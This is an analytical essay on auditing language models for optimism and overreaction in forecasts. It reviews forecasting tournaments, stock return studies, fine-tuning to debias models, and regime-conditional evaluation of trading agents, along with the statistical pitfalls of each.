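Post-training lowered Skew in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family. The versions of each model before and after post-training share the same architecture and original training, so comparing them gives much better evidence about the effect of post-training than comparing companies' finished products would.

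The data support the view that post-training changes how much a model over-claims, and that the direction of that change depends on the model family. They don't support the paper's conclusion that post-training sets the direction of a model's optimism. Llama's post-training may also have made the models more hopeful, or it may have raised their estimates of success and failure equally, and skew would be the same in either case.

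Under the corrected reading, a Skew closer to zero is better, because a consistent model has a Skew of zero. Post-training brought five of the eleven models closer to zero and moved six further away. Llama-3.2-1B went from −33.7 to +7.3, which the paper counts as amplified optimism, but its answers became far more consistent.

Some of the raw models' scores are unreliable because these models often don't follow the requested format. The researchers could read only about 60% of the answers from the two larger raw Llama models and 11% of those from the raw Mistral model. If the unreadable answers differed from the readable ones, part of the measured change is due to the missing answers. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's post-training put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's more on helpfulness, but they did not test this hypothesis.

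### Context, warnings and recommendations

Some of the paper's other results don't depend on Skew. In one experiment, the researchers added one sentence to a scenario, for example that the founder has ten years of experience in the industry or has never worked at a startup. Favorable sentences raised the models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavorable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference between the estimates for the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet.

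This resembles the asymmetry in people's updating, and the same objection applies. The favorable sentences may have been stronger evidence, and without knowing how much a founder's experience should count, nobody can say whether 20 points is too much. The size of the effect still matters to an auditor, because one detail about the founder moved the estimates by about four times the gap between the most and least optimistic of the six models. Clients choose which details to mention, so an advisor with no optimism of its own can still give optimistic answers if they mention mostly favorable ones.

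Another experiment gives more direct evidence of response error. The researchers added evidence in steps, all pointing the same way, and checked whether the models' estimates followed. In English, five models' estimates moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Those moves can be identified as mistakes without knowing the true probability, because the direction of the evidence is known. Some of them may be noise rather than misjudgment, since repeated answers to the same question vary and a small step is easy to miss.

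The warning test is harder to interpret. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. The paper says this removed only about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0, and concludes that a user can't get rid of the bias with a warning. But if both answers fell by that much, Skew would have fallen by about seven. The starting average is also odd, because two answers with a Skew of +10 average 55, not 49.5, so the test may have used only some of the questions. Most importantly, a single average can't show whether GPT-5.4 lowered its estimates of success and raised its estimates of failure, as a model correcting for optimism should.

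The researchers also described the person in the scenario as "you" or as a friend, which changed the results by less than two points. They take this to rule out sycophancy, but none of these versions hinted at which answer the user wanted.

In a smaller experiment with seven models and ten scenarios, the sign of Skew depended on the type of question. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven had negative Skew, as low as −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B. When they rated the significance of opportunities and risks, all seven had positive Skew, between +16 and +42. Cho and Koshiyama describe the models as cautious in their recommendations and optimistic about opportunities.

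Neither description follows, because a score of −69.6 means that Llama's two ratings added up to about 30 out of 200, so it recommended neither option strongly. A cautious advisor would rate acting at 20 and not acting at 80, and would score zero. The options were not exact opposites either. In one scenario, a council could approve a bike lane proposal as it stands or postpone it for further study, and an advisor might reasonably dislike both. The significance ratings for opportunities and risks also need not add up to 100, since a venture can have plenty of both. The experiment does show that a score from one type of question doesn't carry over to another, so anyone auditing an advisor that makes recommendations has to test its recommendations.

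### Bots that expected too much to happen

Forecasts about real events can be checked against what happened, while forecasts about invented scenarios cannot. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models answer the same questions as professional forecasters. The first took place in the third quarter of 2024, with 55 bots. Metaculus compared the median forecast of nine top bots with that of ten professionals, and the professionals' median was significantly more accurate.

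Events that the bot team gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. On the five questions where the team did worst compared with the professionals, it gave a 70% to 75% chance to events that did not happen. Metaculus called this a "positive bias" and noted that a simple correction would help, such as lowering a forecast of 30% to 20%.

The tournament also tested whether forecasts added up. One set of questions was about the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a given date. The probability that it would be above $1.5 trillion must equal the probability that it would be between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion plus the probability that it would be above $2 trillion. On average, the professionals' forecasts for the two parts added up to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole range, while the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. At the bot team's ratio, a forecaster who gave the whole range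 50% would give the two parts a combined 62%. This is another case of over-claiming, but optimism doesn't explain it, because dividing a range in two doesn't make it better news.

Other models of that generation had the same bias toward "yes" without the bots' search tools. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from the platform. On average, they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points, respectively. The training data probably included some of the answers, since all three models were confidently right on 27% of the questions. That would usually make a bias look smaller, so the true bias may have been larger.

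All three models were biased in the same direction, so an auditor who only compared them with each other would have missed most of the error. Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors and likens them to a single oracle with some noise. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though their forecasts favored neither outcome.

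### When yes is bad news

A lean towards "yes" is optimism only if "yes" is the answer people hope for. One tournament asked whether OpenAI would file to go public before a certain date, and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on another date. A bot that overestimates both probabilities is too hopeful about OpenAI's plans and too gloomy about Anthropic's position. The wording matters too, because a bot that leans towards "yes" would look optimistic about a company if asked whether it will survive the year, and pessimistic if asked whether it will fail.

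To separate the two tendencies, an auditor can sort the questions by whether "yes" would be good or bad news for the client, then average the errors in each group. Half the sum of the two averages is the yes-bias, and half the difference is the optimism:

| Error when yes is good news | Error when yes is bad news | Yes-bias | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | +12 | 12 | 0 |
| +12 | −12 | 0 | 12 |
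| +12 | +4 | 8 | 4 |

This is the same calculation as for OptimismBench, except that the errors are measured against what happened. Metaculus drew one calibration curve for all questions, and Spiro averaged the errors over all of them. Their figures are good evidence of a yes-bias in the models of 2024, but they don't show whether those models were optimistic. The outcomes of many questions are also neither good nor bad news for anyone in particular, and an auditor would have to leave those questions out.

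### How often the answer is no

The mix of questions can by itself create an apparent yes-bias. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no. Across the platform the share is around 70%, probably because people tend to ask about changes, most of which don't happen by the deadline.

Suppose a bot hedges by moving every forecast halfway towards 50%. If 20% of the events happen, the right forecasts average 20% and the bot's average 35%, so it appears to have a yes-bias of 15 points. If the questions instead ask whether each event will *not* happen, the right forecasts average 80% and the bot's average 65%, so it appears to have an equally large no-bias. Low base rates caused the same kind of distortion in the studies of how people update.

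Hedging, or keeping forecasts close to 50%, is a response error that subtracting a fixed number of points from every forecast would not fix. It probably caused some of the bias towards "yes" in 2024, because the bot team stayed closer to 50% than the professionals and made far fewer forecasts below 20%. But it probably doesn't explain all of the bias, because hedging would also have made the team's high forecasts too low, and Metaculus describes the team's curve as leaning towards "yes" in general.

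Accuracy scores also depend on the mix of questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models without search on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For events after the models' training, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. A forecaster who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and one who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" answers would have scored 0.216. Knowing the base rate alone would therefore have been enough to achieve about half or more of the models' improvement over 0.25.

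The date of the audit can distort the result in the other direction. A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline passes. Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening during the year, spread evenly over the months. By the end of June, about 15 questions will have resolved "yes" and none will have resolved "no". An auditor who scored only the resolved questions would find that every event forecast at 30% had happened. In a simulation of this effect, *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found that even a perfect forecaster appears to give probabilities that are too low until the last deadline has passed. An early audit could therefore hide a real yes-bias.

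### From yes-bias to near-parity

The yes-bias of 2024 is now mostly gone, at least among the best forecasting bots. In the next tournament, the top bot was well calibrated. Its maker had told the underlying models that only 35% of the platform's questions resolve to "yes".

Other bots still had systematic errors in 2025. After the second-quarter tournament, one bot's maker told Metaculus that positive bias had been "a major issue", so the bot had withheld every yes-or-no forecast above 50%. This rule discarded good forecasts along with bad ones, and the maker came to regret it because bots that answered those questions correctly scored more points.

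Recalibration is a gentler remedy. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a test of Platt scaling on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. This method fits two numbers to past results. One shifts all the forecasts up or down, which corrects level error, and the other spreads them out or pulls them together, which corrects response error. Platt scaling improved the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Removing a constant error of about 13 percentage points would bring the same improvement, so the miscalibration it corrected was not trivial. The improvement doesn't show how much of that miscalibration was a lean towards "yes".

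The gap between the bots and the professionals first widened and then almost closed. The tournaments use a head-to-head score in which zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the bots did worse. The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, by which time the organizers had added multiple-choice and numerical questions that were difficult for the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the team scored −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following tournament, in which four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

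A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

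A head-to-head score doesn't show the direction of a team's errors, but it limits how far they could lean in one direction. A forecaster who says 29% when the right probability is 12% loses an average of about 8.3 points per question to one who says 12%. If the spring 2026 team had made errors of that size on most questions, it would probably have finished well below −1.25, unless it knew much more than the professionals in other respects. A small lean could easily remain, and so could optimism that raises forecasts of good news and lowers forecasts of bad news, as long as the professionals share it.

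These results also concern bots designed to forecast well. The standard instructions for the platform's own bots tell the model that the world usually changes slowly and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. In Metaculus's summary of a survey after the fall 2025 tournament, 40% of the makers of the top 15 prize-winning bots said they calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% in the lower half of the winners. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems. But a founder who asks a chatbot whether a startup will succeed usually gets an answer without a base-rate calculation, a recalibration step or a record of how similar answers turned out.

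## Stock return forecasts that overreact to recent results

An advisor that overreacts to recent results is harder to catch than one that always adds ten points to its forecasts. The constant bias is fairly easy to see once conditions turn bad, but an overreacting advisor's forecasts rise in good times and fall in bad times, as a well-informed advisor's would. Stock returns are useful for testing for overreaction because a model can forecast thousands of them from past numbers alone.

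Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 10,000 cases. They drew 100 months at random from 1926 to 2023 and picked 100 stocks in each, spread evenly across company sizes. In each case, they gave the model five to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed "financial asset" and asked for the next month's expected return, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

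### Forecasts above past and later returns

GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 2.23% a month. This was 0.83 percentage points above the average past return in the requests (1.40%) and 1.08 points above the average return in the following month (1.15%).

The gap between forecasts and past returns is the smaller one, but it is better evidence of optimism because it doesn't depend on what happened next. Bad luck could explain part of the larger gap, between forecasts and later returns, because the 10,000 outcomes come from only 100 months and stocks tend to rise and fall together. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) used about 500 cases and got similar averages (2.0% for the forecasts, 1.38% for past returns and 1.12% for later ones). In that sample, the gap between forecasts and later returns could have been chance (p = 0.11).

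Fewer than one forecast in 200 was below zero, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the optimism to the rarity of negative forecasts. This can't explain much of it, because raising every negative forecast to zero would not change the median forecast, which was 2.27%, compared with 1.29% for the past averages.

The 2025 version adds that the optimism was greatest for the stocks with the lowest past average returns. It also reports that GPT-4o's mean forecast for the average monthly return over the next ten years was 4.11%, which would compound to about 62% a year.

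The low and high figures should enclose 80% of outcomes. In the 10,000 cases they enclosed 76.5%, while the same two percentiles of past returns would have enclosed 79.0%. In the smaller sample the shares were 69.3% and 78.0%. Most of the excess misses in that sample were returns above the high figure, which 19.3% of returns beat when only 10% should have. GPT-4o was therefore too optimistic about the average return but too pessimistic about the best returns, and an auditor who asked only about best cases would have judged it pessimistic. Executives did far worse in a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, where only 36% of market returns fell inside their 80% intervals.

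### Following the latest return

Other experiments in the same paper measured how much the forecasts depend on recent returns. In one, GPT-4o ranked the stocks in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected performance over the coming week. The model saw only the stocks' returns over the previous 12 weeks. When a stock's latest weekly return was ten percentage points higher, GPT-4o ranked it 3.9 places higher on average, and the human contestants ranked it 1.3 places higher. Neither reaction was justified, because the latest week's return didn't reliably predict the next week's, and stocks that had done well two to four weeks earlier went on to do slightly worse.

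The model might have memorized some of these prices from its training data, so Chen and colleagues built similar contests from months that came after the training cutoff. The dependence on the latest week was about as strong.

GPT-4o also overreacted to recent returns when forecasting the whole market. It was given 12 months of returns for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and asked whether the market would go up (scored 1), stay flat (0) or go down (−1) over the next six months. When the latest month's return was five percentage points higher, the model's average answer rose by 0.46. Recent monthly returns had no significant relationship with the market's actual returns over the following six months, so much of the model's optimism after good months was unwarranted.

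### A series with a known best forecast

Nobody knows exactly what forecast the evidence about a real stock warrants, so researchers also test models on artificial series of numbers that they generate from a formula:

next value = average + persistence × (latest value − average) + random shock

Persistence is the share of the latest departure from the average that carries over to the next period. If persistence is 0, the latest value doesn't help with forecasting, and if it is 1, the series doesn't tend to return to any average. The shock is unpredictable and averages zero, so the best forecast is the formula without it.

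Suppose monthly returns average 1% and have a persistence of 0.2. A 5% month is four points above average, and a fifth of that carries over, so the best forecast for the next month is 1.8%. An advisor that assumes a persistence of 0.6 predicts 3.4%. After a −3% month, the best forecast is 0.2%, and this advisor predicts −1.4%. The table compares this advisor with two others that also predict 3.4% after the 5% month.

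| Advisor | After a 5% month | After a −3% month | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the best forecast | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Assumes persistence of 0.6 | 3.4% | −1.4% | 0 |
| Adds 1.6 points | 3.4% | 1.8% | +1.6 |
| Assumes persistence of 0.4 and adds 0.8 points | 3.4% | 0.2% | +0.8 |

Assuming 0.6 makes the advisor's forecast 1.6 points too high after the good month and 1.6 points too low after the bad one. If good and bad months are equally common, these errors cancel and the advisor has no level error. But its forecasts move by 4.8 points when the evidence warrants only 1.6, so its response is 3 instead of 1.

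After a good month, the advisor forecasts a return of 3.4%, when that month's results justify only 1.8%. The advisor tends to overreact to recent results, which makes it too optimistic in a boom. An auditor who only checked whether the optimism disappears in bad times would miss this bias.

The errors cancel on average, but they still reduce a client's returns. A client who borrows at 2% a month to invest whenever the forecast is above 2% will borrow after the 5% month and lose an average of 0.2 percentage points a month. After the −3% month, the same client sells and gives up an expected gain of 0.2%.

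The last advisor in the table has both errors, but they cancel after a −3% month, so an auditor might think its only error is slight overoptimism in booms.

### Separating the errors with a regression

A regression fits a straight line to many forecasts at once:

forecast = level + slope × (latest return − average return)

The level is the advisor's forecast after an ordinary month, and here it should be 1%. The slope is the persistence implied by its forecasts, and it should be 0.2. The advisor that assumes 0.6 has a level of 1% and a slope of 0.6. The one that adds 1.6 points has a level of 2.6% and a slope of 0.2, and the third has a level of 1.8% and a slope of 0.4. All three forecast 3.4% after a 5% month, so the auditor needs months with different returns to fit the line.

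If the auditor doesn't subtract the average return, the level becomes the forecast after a month with a return of zero. The overreacting advisor would forecast 0.4% after such a month, while the best forecast is 0.8%, so the auditor might report a pessimistic level error that doesn't exist.

When the best forecast is unknown, an auditor can instead fit a line that predicts actual outcomes from the forecasts. *Machine Spirits* (2026) applies this check, which the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed in 1969, to language models in asset markets. The line's slope, like a medical model's calibration slope, should be 1. The overreacting advisor's slope is one third because only a third of each move in its forecasts is warranted. Random noise in the forecasts also lowers the slope, so a low value alone doesn't prove overreaction.

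Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed charts of artificial series to models from 2023 and 2024 and applied the first kind of regression to their forecasts. The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came close to the true persistence when forecasting one step ahead. Three smaller models, including GPT-4o, overestimated it, especially when the true persistence was low. The larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them what type of formula had generated the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

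GPT-4o also seems to adjust little for how persistent a series is. Chen and colleagues gave it artificial market returns with persistence ranging from −0.9, where a bad month usually follows a good one, to 0.9, where good months come in long runs. A forecaster that took persistence into account would have reacted very differently to the latest month at these two extremes. In the same test of market direction, GPT-4o gave that month a weight of 5.9 at −0.9 and 6.6 at 0.9.

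### What fine-tuning changed

Asking a model not to overreact helps only a little. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), notes on a talk by Clifton Green, reports that better instructions removed at most a third of the overreaction in GPT-4o, and that an effective fix probably has to change the model itself.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried such a remedy on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further on about 30,000 examples of the desired answers. For these examples, they generated artificial series with an average of zero and six levels of persistence, and used the best forecasts as the answers. The model's original weights stayed fixed, and only a small set of added ones changed, typically less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

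Gao and colleagues tested the model on new series by having it forecast each value twice, first two periods ahead and then one. If outcomes tend to fall short of the forecasts it raised, it raised them too far. Before fine-tuning, on series with no persistence, each extra point of upward revision was associated with an extra shortfall of 0.46 points. Telling the model to be a "sophisticated rational investor" did not help, and a warning about extrapolation (expecting recent trends to continue) helped only somewhat. After fine-tuning, the extra shortfall per point was 0.07 points or less at every level of persistence and no longer statistically significant.

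Noise can distort this test too, because a forecast that is too high by accident produces both a larger upward revision and a larger shortfall. A simpler check is to measure how much the one-period forecasts vary. The table gives their standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average. The figures for the series and the best forecasts follow from the formula, and the others come from the paper. The table leaves out the series with a persistence of 1, which have no fixed standard deviation.

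| True persistence | Series itself | Best forecasts | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the forecasts varied about as much as the series did at every level of persistence, as we would expect from a model that predicted roughly the latest value each time. After fine-tuning, they varied about as much as the best forecasts. The remaining 4.0 in the top row is not a serious error, since the model saw only 40 past values, and even a careful statistician estimating the average and the persistence from those values would get about 4.5.

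After fine-tuning, the two-period forecasts for the three least persistent series averaged about 6, up from between 2 and 3. The correct average is zero. So the training reduced the response error but increased a level error, which the slope in the revision test doesn't measure.

### Whether the correction works on real stocks

To forecast real stocks, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B separately on actual stock returns from 2001 to 2011, rather than reusing the model they had trained on artificial series. The experiment therefore tests whether the method carries over to stocks, not whether learning to forecast artificial series also makes a model better at forecasting stocks.

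The test used 51,724 monthly forecasts for S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. The model received each stock's previous 12 monthly returns, without names or dates.

| | Actual returns | Forecasts before | Forecasts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per month | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Change if the latest month was ten points higher | −0.5 points | +3.9 points | −1.2 points |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen made the same mistake as the hypothetical advisor that assumes too much persistence. Its average forecast was right, but it raised its forecasts sharply for stocks that had just done well, even though those stocks tended to do slightly worse afterwards. Fine-tuning slightly overcorrected this, so the model expected larger reversals than occurred.

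But the average forecast rose to 2.9%, which is 1.8 points a month above what the stocks returned. The model had started with a response error and no visible level error, and it now had a large level error. A client would hear overly hopeful forecasts in most months rather than only after good ones. The paper reports the averages but does not discuss the gap, and concludes that fine-tuning corrected the bias. Fine-tuning did correct the extrapolation, but the regression behind the conclusion can't detect general optimism. It fits a separate level for each company and each month, and these levels absorb any amount that the model adds to all its forecasts.

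The separate level for each month also removes whatever affects all stocks at once. The results therefore show how the model reacts when one stock does better than the others, but not how it reacts when the whole market booms, which matters most to an auditor worried about good times.

The fine-tuned forecasts were still better in some ways. Stocks with higher forecasts now had slightly higher returns, whereas before fine-tuning they had slightly lower ones. But each extra point of forecast return came with only 0.14 points of extra actual return, when it should come with a full point. The new forecasts also varied half as much as the old ones, which probably reduced the total error despite the higher average. Subtracting 1.8 points from each forecast might correct the average, but an auditor would have to check that on later data.

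Better forecasts don't always lead to better trading results. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting forecast quality and trading results separately, because identical forecasts can earn different returns depending on how much a trader stakes on each one and how often they trade.

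## Trading records sorted into rising and falling markets

Trading systems built from language models buy and sell based on their assessments, so researchers can score them on decades of past prices that include both booms and crashes. Scoring an advisor separately in rising and falling markets, called regime-conditional evaluation, seems well suited to auditing hopeful advice, but the result depends heavily on how the auditor classifies each period.

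### Records from a single regime

Most published trading records are too short for a comparison of rising and falling markets. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024) surveys 14 systems tested on real market data. The median test lasted 1.3 years, and the start and end dates were rather arbitrary.

Nguyen and Pham attribute the extraordinary Sharpe ratios of the system tested in early 2024 to a rally in Apple, Alphabet and Amazon. The results in *TradingAgents* (2024) only partly support this. An investor who held the shares would have gained 17.1% on Amazon and 7.8% on Alphabet but lost 5.2% on Apple. The system made its largest profit, 26.6%, on Apple, so a rally in that stock can't explain that profit.

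Still, an auditor can learn little about falling markets from one falling stock over three months. The paper calls its highest Sharpe ratio larger than expected and attributes it to a period with few setbacks. It explains that the test was short because each prediction took 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools. Sharpe ratios are also erratic over such short periods. A strategy with a true ratio of zero will show a ratio above 2 or below −2 in about a third of three-month tests.

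The best evidence Nguyen and Pham found covering both rising and falling markets was a test of a system called HedgeAgents from 2021 to 2023, with a reported return of 405% before trading costs. That three-year total doesn't show how much of the gain came from each type of market.

### Two decades of trades

Li, Kim and colleagues built a much longer test, FINSABER, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2026). It covers 2004 to the start of 2024. They applied it to two published strategies, FinMem and FinAgent, which use models such as GPT-4o to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. The strategies could not bet on falling prices.

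FinMem's results on Microsoft shares show why a longer test was necessary. Its makers had reported a gain of 23.3% over about six months. In a test that ran two months longer, FinMem lost 22.0%, although the shares themselves rose by about a third. Even when Li and colleagues reran the original six months, they got lower returns than first reported, with a gain of 12.8% using GPT-4o and a loss of 7.1% using the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

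FINSABER covers more than 100 stocks drawn from the companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock exchange. A test that uses only today's members leaves out most of the failures, which makes any habit of buying look wiser than it was.

On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. The models may have seen some of these years in their training data, which should have helped them.

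Li and colleagues then sorted the years by the return of the S&P 500. A gain of 20% or more made a bull year, a loss of 20% or more a bear year, and anything between a sideways year. They compared the strategies by their Sharpe ratios:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / volatility

The risk-free return is what an investor could earn without taking risks, set here at 3% a year. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. An investment that returns 11% a year with a volatility of 16% has a ratio of (11 − 3) / 16 = 0.5, and one that returns less than 3% has a negative ratio.

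| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

In sideways years, buy and hold scored 0.48 and FinAgent scored slightly above zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the language-model strategies are too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets, which would mean they adjust too little to market conditions.

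The bear-market half of this conclusion rests on a single crash, however many stocks the test covers. The only bear year in the two decades under the paper's rule is 2008, because the index fell by just under 20% in 2022 and so narrowly missed the threshold.

### The forecaster's dilemma

A more basic problem with sorting years by their results is that even an ideal forecaster would look too cautious in bull markets and too optimistic in bear markets.

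Suppose stock returns average 8% a year, and the evidence available each January can predict a tenth of their variance (the square of their standard deviation). An ideal forecaster uses all of this evidence and adds no optimism or pessimism. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give a formula for what such a forecaster will have said, on average, before a particular result. It assumes that forecasts and surprises follow bell curves. With these numbers, it becomes:

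average ideal forecast = 8% + 0.1 × (actual return − 8%)

The ideal forecaster predicted an average return of 9.7% before years in which the market gained 25%, and 4.7% before years in which it lost 25%. An auditor who sorts the years by result finds that the forecasts were 15.3 points too low in the great years and 29.7 points too high in the terrible ones, even though nobody could have made better forecasts from the same evidence. Most of the gain in a great year comes from good surprises, so selecting the great years also selects the good surprises.

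The same mistake distorts the measured response. The forecasts differ by five points between the two groups of years, and the forecasts warranted by the evidence also differ by five points, so the true response is 1. Dividing by the 50-point difference in results instead gives 0.1, which makes it look like the forecasts severely failed to react.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts the average daily sales of thousands of products. On any given day some products don't sell at all, and the forecasts for those products were all too high, because any sensible forecast of average sales is above zero. A manager who checked only the unsold products would conclude that the forecasts were too optimistic, however good they were.

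Sorting by results also favors biased advisors, those with built-in optimism in booms and those with constant pessimism in crashes. An advisor that added 15.3 points to every ideal forecast would look perfectly accurate in the +25% years. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated cases, comparing the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately far too high. Across all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the inflated one. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the inflated forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

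Forecasters can face serious consequences for failing to warn the public. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in a case about such a failure. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

The dilemma matters less when the evidence is strong. If advisors could predict 90% of the variance in yearly returns from the evidence, the ideal forecast before a +25% year would average 23.3%, close to the actual return. Sorting caused no trouble in the example of the two advisors in a boom and a slump because the evidence showed which regime they were in. Yearly stock returns are much harder to predict.

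### What the Sharpe ratios rule out

The dilemma doesn't explain FINSABER's poor results in bull years. Li and colleagues compared the strategies with buy and hold, which makes no forecasts, over the same years. A strategy that was merely cautious should have had a Sharpe ratio similar to buy and hold's.

Suppose stocks return 23% in a bull year with a volatility of 16%, while cash returns 3%. The ratio of return above cash to volatility is 1.25. An investor who keeps half the money in stocks and half in cash earns 13% with a volatility of 8%. This investor earns ten percentage points less than one who holds only stocks, but has the same ratio.

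In FINSABER's formulas, unlike in this example, cash earns nothing and a strategy is either fully invested in a stock or out of it, so staying out does lower the ratio somewhat. But a rough calculation suggests that a strategy that stayed out on random days would have to be out about three quarters of the time for its ratio to fall from 0.61 to 0.12. Its volatility would then be about half that of buy and hold. FinAgent's volatility over the whole test was higher, at 96% of buy and hold's on randomly chosen stocks and 82% on the stocks that had recently risen the most.

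Excessive caution is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for FinAgent's poor results in bull years. Bad timing and trading fees are more likely reasons. FinMem traded so often that its fees were proportionally five to nine times FinAgent's. GPT-4o's forecasts tended to follow the latest return, which could explain the bad timing, since a trader who does the same buys after rises and sells after falls. FINSABER did not test this explanation.

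The bear-market ratios are harder to interpret, because a negative Sharpe ratio can make a safe strategy look worse than a risky one. Suppose a stock loses 15% with a volatility of 45%, and the risk-free rate is 3%. Buy and hold has a ratio of (−15 − 3) / 45 = −0.40. A strategy that keeps a tenth of its money in the stock and the rest in cash that earns no interest loses only 1.5%, with a volatility of 4.5%, but its ratio is (−1.5 − 3) / 4.5 = −1.0. FinMem's −0.97 could therefore mean that it lost heavily or that it spent much of the crash in cash.

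Neither strategy could have been more aggressive than buy and hold, which is always fully invested. Li and colleagues also split the returns into market exposure and alpha, and found exposures of 0.20 to 0.76, where 1 means moving one for one with the market. "Too aggressive" can only mean that the strategies should have held even less stock in 2008. Whether they should have depends on what they could have known at the time, which a Sharpe ratio doesn't measure. A more direct test would compare the share of money each strategy kept in stocks with the share that the evidence warranted that day.

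### Regimes known in advance

An auditor can avoid the dilemma by defining regimes with information available when the advisor gave its advice. For example, the auditor could sort years by the previous year's return, the level of interest rates, or whether published figures already showed a recession. Surprises then don't affect which group a year falls into, so they tend to cancel out within each group.

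Suppose the evidence at the start of each year warrants a forecast of 3%, 8% or 13%, each equally often. Over many years, the actual returns in each group will average the forecast that the evidence warranted. The table shows what four advisors would forecast.

| Advisor | Weak outlook (3%) | Average outlook (8%) | Strong outlook (13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Adds five points | 8% | 13% | 18% |
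| Doubles every departure from 8% | −2% | 8% | 18% |
| Always says 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

A level error produces the same gap in every group, while the gap from a response error changes sign between weak and strong outlooks.

Sorting the records by results would make the advisor that adds five points look much better. Under the earlier assumptions, it would have forecast an average of 14.7% before the +25% years, closer to the result than the ideal forecaster's 9.7%.

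The other remedy is to group cases by forecast. For example, the auditor averages the returns that followed all the advisor's forecasts of about 18%. Lerch and colleagues explain that an ideal forecaster passes this test, and Tichy recommends it to retailers. For the advisor that adds five points, returns average 13% after forecasts of 18%, 8% after forecasts of 13%, and 3% after forecasts of 8%. The shortfall is always five points, so the level error is just as visible.

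Grouping results by forecast spares the auditor from deciding which market conditions matter. But it misses an advisor that always forecasts an 8% return, which looks perfectly calibrated if returns average 8%. Grouping by market conditions known in advance exposes such an advisor, so an auditor who has to choose between the two methods should prefer it.

Even for clients who care mainly about crashes, it is better to ask the advisor for the probability of a crash every year and score every answer than to look only at crash years. Suppose crashes happen once in 20 years. In the crash year, an advisor that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one that always says 5% gets 0.90. Over all 20 years, the first still averages 0.25, but the second averages 0.05. Lerch and colleagues describe more general scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes but still use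 every case. In their simulation, the best possible forecast ranked first again under these scores.

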